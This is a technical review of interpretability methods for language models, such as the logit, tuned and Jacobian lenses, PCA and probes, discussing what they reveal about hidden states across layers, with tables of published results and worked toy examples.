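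To rule out general damage, the researchers made the same exchange in directions with medium singular values, chosen to raise prediction error on ordinary text as much as the original exchange did. This control left Qwen's copying largely intact.

They then used questions with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and measured how often the model preferred the passage's answer. For comparison, they asked yes-or-no questions about cities without any passage. This time they shuffled the weakly read parts between positions within each text, in layers 20 to 23:

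| Model and test | No change | Weakly read part shuffled | Control directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap (passage) | 88% | 22% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA (passage) | 98% | 54% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, cities (no passage) | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap (passage) | 83% | 65% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA (passage) | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cities (no passage) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

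In Qwen, these directions seem to matter for using the passage but hardly at all for recalling facts. In the shuffled model, the answer learned in training became more likely, but an unrelated answer did too, by almost the same amount, so the model had not simply switched to recalling the learned answer.

These results are compatible with Cancedda's. Cancedda judged the exchange by the average error on ordinary text, and Kuleshova and colleagues also found that this error changed little in most layers. Copying a specific item from the text is too small a part of ordinary prediction to affect the average much. But the effect was much weaker in Llama, so the finding may not hold for models in general.

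### Small changes in the logits that decide the answer

Weakly read directions can also matter at the end of the model, where no later layer can use them. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* gives the example "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" are both likely. A small shift in the difference between their logits can change which one ranks higher.

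Singular values measure something else, namely the change across the whole vocabulary, with every token counted equally. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

½ Σ p_t p_u (δ_t − δ_u)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens t and u, p is a token's probability, and δ is the change in its logit. Pairs of unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing.

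Suppose "glass" has a probability of 52.5 percent and "cup" 47.5 percent. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.2 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.2 puts "cup" ahead with 57 percent. Now suppose all 50,000 logits in the vocabulary move by 0.01, each randomly up or down. The squared length of this second change is over 60 times larger, but its expected effect on the prediction, measured by the formula, is about 800 times smaller.

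The paper tested this on ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by replacing the part of the final hidden state in the weakest 5 percent of directions with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the prediction several times as much on average. The effect varied a lot between documents, and the change in prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47 to 68 percent of them, depending on the model.

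A direction can have only a weak effect on logits across the vocabulary and still determine which of two leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", the model ranks first. The logit lens might not reveal this, because those two words may not be among the direction's top tokens.

### How a small part of a hidden state can matter most

The Jacobian lens accounts for the effects of later layers, but it also leaves most of a hidden state unexplained. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states as sums of a few J-lens vectors, each belonging to one token, with no negative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. For a typical hidden state in the middle layers, after about 25 vectors, adding more helped no more than adding random directions. Together, those 25 or so vectors explained at most 10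 percent of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

The researchers then did the same for vectors that represent single concepts. To get each vector, they recorded the hidden state just before Claude's response to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. The best approximation with 16 J-lens vectors explained a median of only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance.

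To find out which part the model uses, they asked it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They exchanged the vector for the item it had chosen with the vector for another item from the same category, and counted how often the new item reached the top five predictions:

| What they exchanged | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The two items' J-lens vectors | 88% |
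| The J-space part of the two concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the two concept vectors | 5% |

When they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the 5 percent fell to zero, so even the small effect of the remainder depended on later layers converting the remainder into J-space content.

This result is partly due to the design of the lens, which selects directions for their effect on output words. The researchers also made all the exchanged vectors equally long, although the J-space part is naturally much shorter than the rest. In a related experiment, however, they added each part separately and asked the model to report the concept. The part outside the J-space produced few correct reports, even when added at several times the strength.

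A test with unstated intermediate steps is more informative, because the model doesn't have to name the concept. The researchers built vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split them the same way. In 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 percent of the time, or 6 percent when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed. Here too, the J-space part carried only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

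A vector's effect depends on both its length, which variance measures, and how strongly later layers respond to it. If the J-space part has 6.5 percent of the concept vector's variance, it has about 25 percent of the vector's length, and the remainder has about 97 percent. (The squares of the two lengths add up to the square of the full length.) The J-space part then has the larger effect if later layers respond to it more than about four times as strongly, per unit of length, as to the remainder.

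Gurnee and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. At that ratio, the J-space part would have about two and a half times the effect of the rest. This estimate is rough because they measured each direction on its own, and a block may respond differently when the rest of the hidden state is present.

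PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can easily put the directions that matter for the answer far down the list. Rarity makes this worse. If a direction has strength a in a fraction p of texts and 0 in the others, its variance is

p (1 − p) a²

A "France" direction with strength 10 in 1 percent of texts and 0 in the rest has a variance of about 1. A format difference that is +3 in half of the texts and −3 in the other half has a variance of 9. PCA therefore ranks the format difference higher, even though the "France" direction is more than three times as strong when present.

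Weakly read directions add to the problem. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that they account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length. If they also vary a lot between texts, they can fill the first few components, and the logit lens would then return more or less arbitrary tokens for those components. Using narrow datasets and averaging per concept reduces both problems, but only for contrasts the researcher already has in mind.

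### Properties the model uses without naming them

A model can use information that doesn't appear in the list of words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the Jacobian lens readings of the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They found a similar result for the past tense.

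The result for line lengths was clearer because the researchers also intervened. They asked Claude to continue passages whose lines were roughly equal in length. Claude broke the lines in about the right place, but the readings contained essentially no numbers. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks did not move.

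When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and Claude answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Claude could therefore use the line length in two ways, and only one depended on directions that the lens can read.

A word can also appear in the readings when the model isn't using it for the task. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued the text in Spanish.

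The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Much of what a model does well therefore doesn't seem to depend on the content the lens shows best.

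### Concepts without a token of their own

The standard lenses can only list tokens from the vocabulary. They show "prompt injection" as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together. A fragment such as "phot" could be the start of "photosynthesis", "photograph" or "photon". Nearby words in the list may suggest which one is right, but the reader is still guessing from context. The template lens and the oracle lens can give longer expressions, but they introduce the errors described earlier.

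An abstract concept may have no obvious word. In one test, the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for countries, months, animals and number words, then checked whether Claude's answers to questions about them changed to match. They did in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in directions that don't match the tokens for the numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

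Several words in a reading can also stand for one idea. After Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the readings included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few more animals, nearly all 80 animals in the list were among the top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, including those Claude had not read yet. The words more likely represented the category they share than 80 separately remembered items.

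The list also doesn't show how its words relate to one another. "France", "Germany" and "defeated" would fit a text in which either country won. The model may well represent who defeated whom, but a ranking of separate tokens can't show this.

### Information at other positions

A reading covers one position, but attention lets the model fetch information from any earlier one. In lists of unrelated words, the readings at any comma showed only about six of the earlier words, and older ones dropped out. The hidden states at their positions were still available, so the model hadn't necessarily lost them.

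Another experiment shows how such information can influence a later answer. A user's message asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought, and the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the hidden states of that message. The model did not name lightning until it reached the relevant point in its answer.

Attention heads seem to carry such information forward. When the researchers switched off the 1 percent of middle-layer heads that best passed on J-lens directions, the rate at which the model reported the added concept fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate. Someone who reads only the last position may therefore miss a concept that the model will use a few tokens later.

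The logit lens also doesn't show the attention pattern. Each head computes weights that determine how much it takes from each earlier position, and these weights are not part of the residual stream. The lens can decode what a head adds to the hidden state, but not which positions it came from.

### How much information reaches the logits

In the examples so far, the lens left out information that the model had. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information is lost between a model's hidden states and its words. They showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover details of the picture from the model's hidden states or its logits.

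The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show the pattern. The first two columns are for computer-generated scenes and the last is for photographs in which the question was not about people:

| Information given to the probe | Colour of the object in question | Average error in number of other objects | Whether a person is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% | 0.60 | 94% |
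| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Highest final logits, two per layer of the model | 85% | 1.27 | 73% |

The third and last rows use the same number of values, roughly 70 to 80. The final logits for "yes" and "no" alone contain almost no information about these details. But the highest 70 to 80 final logits reveal the colour as well as the best hidden state does, and the rest of the picture about as well as the tuned-lens scores do.

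The colour result arises partly because many of the questions name the colour. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also found that probes using even fewer logits could recover, with high accuracy, properties of the object that the question had not mentioned.

A token's exact score can therefore carry information unrelated to the token's meaning. W_U produces many more logits than the hidden state has coordinates, so if none of its singular values is 0, the full set of logits determines the normalised hidden state exactly. In practice, very small singular values make some of that state hard to recover. Most of the information loss comes from keeping only a few top words and ignoring their scores.

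Converting hidden states to logits loses more information in the middle layers than in the final layer. The probes worked best on hidden states from intermediate layers, but they almost always did worse on the tuned-lens logits from any one of those layers than on the final logits.

The researchers point out that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. But if someone else can recover the information, privacy is at risk whether or not the model uses it. Several commercial services give users the 20 highest logits for each answer. With only those, the probes still identified the colour in up to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model.

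## Why early and middle layers read differently

Lenses typically give noise in a model's early layers, sensible words in the middle layers and the model's next-token prediction at the end. The noise could mean that the early layers contain little, or only that the lens can't read what they contain. Since several causes produce the same noise, researchers have to compare the lens with other methods to tell them apart.

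### Three explanations for an unreadable layer

Suppose two prompts have the answers "Berlin" and "Paris", and the model's final hidden states for them are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). As before, the vectors in W_U are (2, 0, 0) for "Berlin", (0, 2, 0) for "Paris" and (1, 1, 0) for "city".

An early layer might hold both answers in coordinates that differ from the final layer's, as in representational drift. After a quarter turn in the plane of the first two coordinates, the states would be (−1, 3, 0) and (−3, 1, 0), and the logit lens would rank "Paris" first for both prompts.

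The model might also not have computed the answers yet. Both states would then be something like (1, 1, 0), and no method could show which prompt has which answer.

Or the states might differ in a way that doesn't correspond to words, such as (1, 1, 3) and (1, 1, −3). W_U ignores the third coordinate, so the lens gives every token a probability of one third for both states, but later layers could still use that coordinate to determine the answer.

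Each explanation leads to different expectations for a corrected lens (tuned or Jacobian), for a classifier trained to find the content, and for PCA:

| Explanation | Logit lens | Corrected lens | Trained classifier | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different coordinates | Unrelated or wrong words | Sensible words | Finds the content | Can separate the texts, but the component reads as unrelated words |
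| Not computed yet | Unrelated words or shallow guesses | Noise or common words | Chance level | No separation by this content |
| Present but not word-like | Unrelated words | Little or nothing | Finds the content | Can separate the texts, but the component reads as unrelated words |

None of these methods is conclusive. Like the tuned lens, a classifier can learn to produce "Paris" from "France" before the model has retrieved any capital. The tuned lens could also learn to turn the third coordinate in the last example into "Berlin" or "Paris", which would look like a simple difference in coordinates. PCA can miss content that varies little.

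More than one of these explanations can apply to the same layer. A layer can hold one piece of information in coordinates that differ from the final layer's, hold another that no word expresses, and lack a third.

### Early layers assemble words

A lens that reads out next-token predictions misses much of what early layers do, because a lot of their work concerns the current word. Tokenizers split many words into fragments such as "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which means "unhappiness". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea that early layers put such words back together to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022.

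Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea mainly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier labelled each hidden state as word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. At the last token of a word, its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61 percent, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

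To find out which word the model had recognised, they split single-token words into fragments, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then read the hidden state at the last fragment with a modified logit lens, comparing it with the input embeddings instead of W_U because they wanted the current word, not the next one. At layer 15, the whole word had the closest embedding in more than 80 percent of cases. With typos instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40 percent.

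Words that have no token of their own have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers used Patchscopes for them. They inserted the hidden state of the word's last fragment into a prompt to repeat a word twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word in up to 64 percent of cases. For about 23 percent of words, it failed with every layer.

Attention and feed-forward blocks seem to divide the work of combining fragments into words. In the first two or three layers, a word's last fragment attends strongly to the fragment before it, and this attention then falls by up to 90 percent. The feed-forward blocks add something close to the whole word's embedding, usually a few layers before that embedding dominates the hidden state. When the researchers split words like "eating" into fragments and deleted only the updates that matched the whole word, the word was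 readable with the lens in 18 percent of cases instead of 85. Deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

The deletions also made Llama 2 worse at naming capitals. When a country's name was split in two, the model named its capital correctly 88 percent of the time. Deleting random feed-forward updates lowered this to 74 percent, and deleting the updates that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 percent, so later layers use the assembled word.

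Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, place the process even earlier. They swapped hidden states between matched pairs of texts and traced the process in Llama 2 7B to two stages within layer 1. Across twelve models, the depth depended on how the model represents token order. Models with rotary position encoding, which most newer models use, needed one to five layers, while older designs with a learned vector for each position needed five to ten.

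So the same process in the same model seems to happen at layer 1, layers 5 to 7 or layer 15, depending on the method. These results may be compatible. Exchanging hidden states shows where the model does the essential computation, while the comparison with input embeddings succeeds only when the result resembles a known token. Patchscopes may succeed at an earlier layer because the inserted vector passes through the model's layers again, and this second pass can finish an incomplete word. In general, the layer where a word becomes readable is only an upper limit on the layer where the model computed it.

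A layer can be unreadable partly because it represents the current word in different coordinates from those of W_U. Kaplan and colleagues fitted rotations from hidden states to the input embeddings and to W_U, using only existing tokens, and then briefly trained a further correction. They used the results to add whole words to the vocabulary. On Arabic Wikipedia, the otherwise unchanged model correctly predicted the new whole-word tokens 40 percent of the time, while the original model had correctly predicted the first fragment of the same words 41 percent of the time.

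### Frequent words as early guesses

In early layers, the tuned lens often gives words like "the". Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the model not having computed the next word yet, which makes a common word its best guess. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens dominated the first layer's readings but made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. The final prediction differed from the first layer's reading about 80 percent of the time when that reading was one of these ten tokens, and nearly always when it was a rare token.

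How the tuned lens is trained could also produce this pattern. Frequent tokens contribute most to the KL divergence that the lens minimises, so it might learn to decode them well and rare ones badly. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a bias would appear at every layer, but frequent tokens dominate only the early ones. They also trained a new lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training objective by a factor of 1,000, to about the level of a much rarer word, and "the" was still the second most common top reading in early layers.

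This makes it unlikely that the result for "the" comes from overtraining on that word. It is weaker evidence that the model itself predicts the frequent words, because they could come from the tuned lens's learned constant. They would rank first in early layers and fall in later ones, once the hidden states contain enough information to outweigh the constant. Even with the weight of one token reduced, the others could still produce this effect.

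The early layers don't seem to contain much about the next word, whether "the" comes from the hidden state or only from the lens. Reading an average hidden state with the same lens would help distinguish the two. If "the" ranked first there too, we would learn little about a particular text from seeing "the" in its readout.

The same problem affects another of Gupta and colleagues' results. Determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. They conclude that easy words need fewer layers. But a lens that ranks "the" first in early layers regardless of the input will also be right early whenever the answer is "the".

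Their results on facts are harder to explain this way, because the answers are rarely common words. When Pythia correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The last token is easier to predict once the model has written "New York".

### What the Jacobian lens finds at each depth

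The Jacobian lens shows more clearly how content changes with depth, because it corrects for changing coordinates without training on the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its readings from Claude were noise in roughly the first third of the layers, task-related concepts in a middle band, and the next token in the last few layers, which the paper compares to a motor system.

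In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The middle layers gave "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words for the task itself, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In another experiment, Claude had to count the characters in each line of a text without writing the numbers down. At the end of a 40-character line, the readings began with "lines", "sentence" and "length" and later included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and "fifty".

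These results help separate the three explanations. In part of the middle band, the logit lens still gives only fragments, as it did on the prompt about Mars. Different coordinates are a good explanation for those layers, because correcting for them makes the content readable.

In the first third of the layers, the correction no longer helps much. Some information about the next word is probably missing there, but other information is clearly present. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers that predicted, from the first layers of Qwen2.5-3B, how often a given letter occurs in a token, with over 90 percent accuracy. Spelling and rhyming require such information, but it isn't a candidate for the next word, so a list of tokens may never show it.

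The noise itself is weaker evidence because effects that differ between texts can cancel out in the Jacobian lens's average. The risk is greater for early hidden states, which have many layers ahead of them.

### Content before wording

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents the meaning of its answer before it represents the specific word. They gave Llama 2 prompts whose answer is a single, obvious word in a language other than English. One prompt required translating the French "fleur" into Chinese, which is 花. If the middle layers gave "flower", they would have the right meaning in the wrong language. The researchers used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, and repeated the tests in German, French and Russian.

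"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoids the tuned lens because it would have shown the final Chinese output at earlier layers, hiding the English readings the experiment was meant to detect.

In the translation task, the 80 layers of the largest model fell into three bands:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
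| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary. A uniform distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens has about 15 bits, so the lens decodes almost nothing from the first half of the layers, where the entropy is 14 bits. The order was the same in the other model sizes and in a task where the model had to fill in a missing word.

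Token energy measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the token vectors. It is calculated by dividing the average squared cosine similarity between the hidden state and all token vectors by the same average among the token vectors themselves, then taking the square root. At a token energy of 20 percent, the hidden state's average squared similarity to the token vectors is 1/25 of a typical token's. Most of the hidden state therefore lies in directions that matter little for the next word, though later layers can use them.

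Low token energy, which Wendler and colleagues connect with the high entropy of the first half, can't be the whole reason why early layers are unreadable. It is just as low in the middle band, where the lens gives clear answers. Token energy averages over 32,000 tokens and barely changes when a hidden state moves towards a few of them. Around layer 40, the hidden state begins to favour particular words, which is what we would expect if the model had just computed the meaning of the answer.

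### Does the model work in English?

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words because about 90 percent of the training data was English. They consider this more likely than the model translating its input into English, working out the answer, and translating it back.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept of a flower and the second represents Chinese. The vectors in W_U are (2, 0) for "flower" and (1.5, 1.5) for 花. A hidden state of (3, 0) represents the concept but no language, yet the lens gives "flower" 67 percent and 花 33 percent. If later layers add (0, 3), the state becomes (3, 3), and the lens gives 花 73 percent. The lens's top token changes from English to Chinese, although the model never represented English.

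The reading also depends on which words have their own token, because a lens can only return those words. English words usually have one. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose together with that of English, while in the other languages English still rose first. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian words.

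In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared hidden states directly, without converting them to words. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations, measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each sentence and its translation, and subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs. In all four models, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

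Under the logit lens, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation was more probable than chance in the early layers of Llama 3 8B. From layer 17 to layer 31, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, even though the text was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the Chinese word was more probable in intermediate layers when the text was English.

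BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had no clear language in its middle layers. The top tokens there were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, although the hidden states for translations were similar. These layers could hold content that is shared across languages but isn't word-like. But the logit lens is known to work badly on BLOOM, so the content might just as well be in different coordinates from the ones the lens assumes. A corrected lens could help decide between these explanations.

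The same approach works for arithmetic. Wu and colleagues ran PCA on the W_U vectors of ten number words and the ten matching numerals, then projected Llama 3's hidden states onto the components while the model was completing sums. The states passed through the region near the words ("five") before they reached the numerals ("5"). Because the components come from W_U and not from the hidden states, the plot shows only how the states move between words and numerals, and the states could be far from both in other directions.

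Wu and colleagues also report that changing the hidden states with English words predictably changes the output for other languages and kinds of input. This shows that the model uses the shared representation, but not whether that representation is English. In the toy example, adding the vector for "flower" strengthens the concept, so it would make 花 more likely too.

Later work on a more multilingual model supports a middle position. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced mix of 23 languages, with Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. The intermediate readings were mainly English in Llama 3.1 and mainly Chinese in the adapted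 Llama 2. Across 54 translation tasks, the output language influenced the readings more than the input language did.

English still had the highest probability in Aya, so the researchers consider their hypothesis only partly confirmed. In the English-to-Chinese example, English is also the input language, so it is hard to tell whether English serves as an intermediate step. Their lens formula omits the final normalisation, which makes the probabilities hard to compare across layers and models.

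On balance, the evidence favours concepts that are shared across languages but lie closest to the words of a model's main training language. A better test would use words that are ambiguous only in English. For example, the German "Fledermaus" means the animal, but the English "bat" can also mean a piece of sports equipment. If a model translated "Fledermaus" into Chinese through the English word, it should sometimes give the Chinese word for the sports equipment.

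### Late layers settle on an output

Gupta and colleagues found a turning point in multiple-choice tasks that they could confirm without a lens. Their tasks included MMLU (exam questions with the answers A to D) and a sentiment test (with the answers "positive" and "negative"). They took the hidden state at the last position from Pythia 6.9B's run on a sentiment example and inserted it at the same layer during a run on an MMLU question.

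If they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. If they did it from a certain layer onwards, the model answered "positive" or "negative", which makes no sense for an exam question. The hidden state at that position therefore doesn't determine the kind of answer until about the middle of the model. In three of the four models, the tuned lens showed the permitted answers first taking the top ranks at nearly the same layer. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" was among the top tokens but wasn't one of the options.

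The last layers don't always improve the answer. In the Llama 2 example from 2023, the probability of "Berlin" fell in the last layers as other continuations became more likely. Datta and colleagues make the stronger claim that models counting letters often compute the right number and then suppress it.

They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct counts were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1". But classifiers trained on the hidden state at the end of the word recovered the right count with over 80 percent accuracy in most layers. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the classifiers' accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80 percent. The classifiers worked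 whether or not the model's answer was right.

To find where the models go wrong, the researchers used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points. In the last layer, the attention block widened it by about 9 points and the feed-forward block by about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward block widened the gap by about 7.5 points, which was nearly all of the effect.

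A growing gap doesn't necessarily mean suppression, however. Suppose "1" has a probability of 10 percent before the last layer and the correct "2" has 8 percent, with the rest spread over unrelated tokens. If the last layer raises them to 50 and 40 percent, the gap grows from 2 to 10 points, although "2" has become five times as likely and the ratio between the two is unchanged. The researchers also measured the gap only on prompts the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead at the end.

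The classifiers also had an easier task than the model. Each was trained for a single letter, while the model has to identify from the prompt which letter to count. So the results show that the information is available, but not that the model had arrived at the right number. Better evidence for suppression comes from one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B. Replacing its output with its output from a prompt that the model answered correctly made the correct answer less likely, by 10 to 15 percent on the researchers' scale. This suggests that the head suppresses the right answer, at least in that model.

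### Why the most useful layer is not the most readable

A hidden state can be useful for other tasks even when it gives poor token readouts. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues used the hidden states of every layer to represent whole texts in 32 tasks, including classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking search results. They tested Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The best layer was often near the middle, and it beat the last one by 2 to 16 percent on average. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already reported a gain of at least 2 percent.

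In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the last. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the 24 layers of a model were equally good and differed only by chance, one of the others would still beat the last in 23 out of 24 cases. Stronger evidence is that scores averaged over all 32 tasks peak in the middle layers of very different models. Earlier studies summarised in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) also found that information about meaning is not always strongest in the final layer.

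Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers have discarded irrelevant detail but still keep most of what matters, while the last layer is too specialised in predicting the next token. To measure this compression, they use an entropy that is closely related to PCA:

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the total squared length that lies along the i-th singular direction, which is the same as explained variance except that the data aren't centred. The entropy is low when a few directions dominate. It drops sharply in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, but changes less in BERT.

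A single very long hidden state may explain the drop in entropy more simply than the compression of meaning does. If the first token's hidden state is 100 times as long as each of the 99 that follow, it accounts for 99 percent of the total squared length, and the entropy is close to zero whatever the other tokens contain. Many models have such a first token in their middle layers. Rescaling all hidden states to the same length, or leaving out the first token, would show how much of the drop remains.

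In a simple example of specialisation in the next token, the first coordinate of a hidden state represents the topic of a text and the second represents the next word, with two equally common options for each. In a middle layer, the topic coordinate is ±3 and the next-word coordinate is ±1. In a late layer, they are ±1 and ±6. The vectors in W_U for the two possible words are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

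| Measure | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a topic classifier | 99.9% | 84% |
| Similarity of two texts with the same topic but different next words | 0.80 | −0.95 |
| First principal component | Topic, 90% | Next word, 97% |
| Probability the logit lens gives to the right next word | 71% | 94% |

The first row assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and the other rows ignore noise. The late layer is better for the lens and worse for everything that depends on the topic. Tasks that compare texts by similarity are affected most, because the late-layer vectors for two texts on the same topic point in nearly opposite directions. A classifier is affected less, since it can learn to ignore the second coordinate.

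The classifier would be perfect in both layers without the noise, so a weaker result in a late layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has deleted the information. The part of the activation that carries it may just be small compared with the rest. For the same reason, the first principal component can change its meaning between two layers even though both coordinates still represent the same things.

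## How to test whether a reading is right

Sensible words are weak evidence that a reading is right, whatever layer they come from. Researchers can test a reading better by applying the lens where they already know what it should find, or by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as the reading implies.

### Sums hidden behind dots

*Reading Between the Dots*, the study in which DeepSeek-V3 added two numbers while processing meaningless dots, also included a second large model, Kimi K2, and three other tasks. These asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, one letter in the name of a city or chemical element, and the result of a short chain of equations. In each of the four tasks, the model needs a value that it never writes down, such as Mozart's age at death in a question that adds 93 to it. The dots improved the answers, raising DeepSeek's accuracy on the equations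 from 31 to 61 percent.

The researchers applied the logit lens at every position of the dots (or of other fillers, such as counting) in layers 30 to 60. From each token's probability, they subtracted its average over all examples at the same layer and position, which removes tokens that always rank high. They added up the remainders and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question. Sonnet then had to guess the hidden value:

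| Hidden value | Model | In the top two tokens | In Sonnet's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Name of a city or element | DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Middle step of the equations | DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% |

These percentages cover only questions the model answered correctly. The third column ranks only tokens of the right kind (numbers or words), and for the atomic numbers both had to be present.

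Sonnet might have guessed well just by knowing what such tasks usually involve. To rule this out, the researchers gave it the token list from a different question, and its success rate fell to around 1 percent. They also kept only the numbers in DeepSeek's lists for the two atomic numbers. Sonnet's success rate then fell from 82 to 36 percent, about the same as the rate from taking the top two numbers.

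In a third control, they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39 percent of cases. The paper concludes that Sonnet selects candidates from the list rather than generating its own, but this seems too strong for DeepSeek. Sonnet presumably recognised words like "uranium" and supplied the atomic number from its own knowledge. The result is still evidence about the hidden states, because the element's name came from them, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had already retrieved the number.

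The lens also gave different readings when the model failed. In one version of the atomic number task, the correct sum was among DeepSeek's top two numbers for 22 percent of the questions it answered correctly and 2 percent of those it got wrong. The two atomic numbers were easier to find when the answer was wrong, so the researchers infer that DeepSeek had retrieved both numbers but failed to add them. Part of the gap between 22 and 2 percent is unavoidable, because the correct sum is also the correct answer, and a model about to give a wrong answer will tend to show that answer in its late layers instead.

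The two atomic numbers were most readable at layers 50 and 51 of about 60, and the sum at layer 59. The plain lens results match those of the Jacobian lens mentioned earlier, down to the exact layers and positions, which makes it less likely that the plain lens missed something by using the wrong coordinates. But the hidden value in every task is a number or a name, so the tasks don't show how well either lens would find a goal or an intention.

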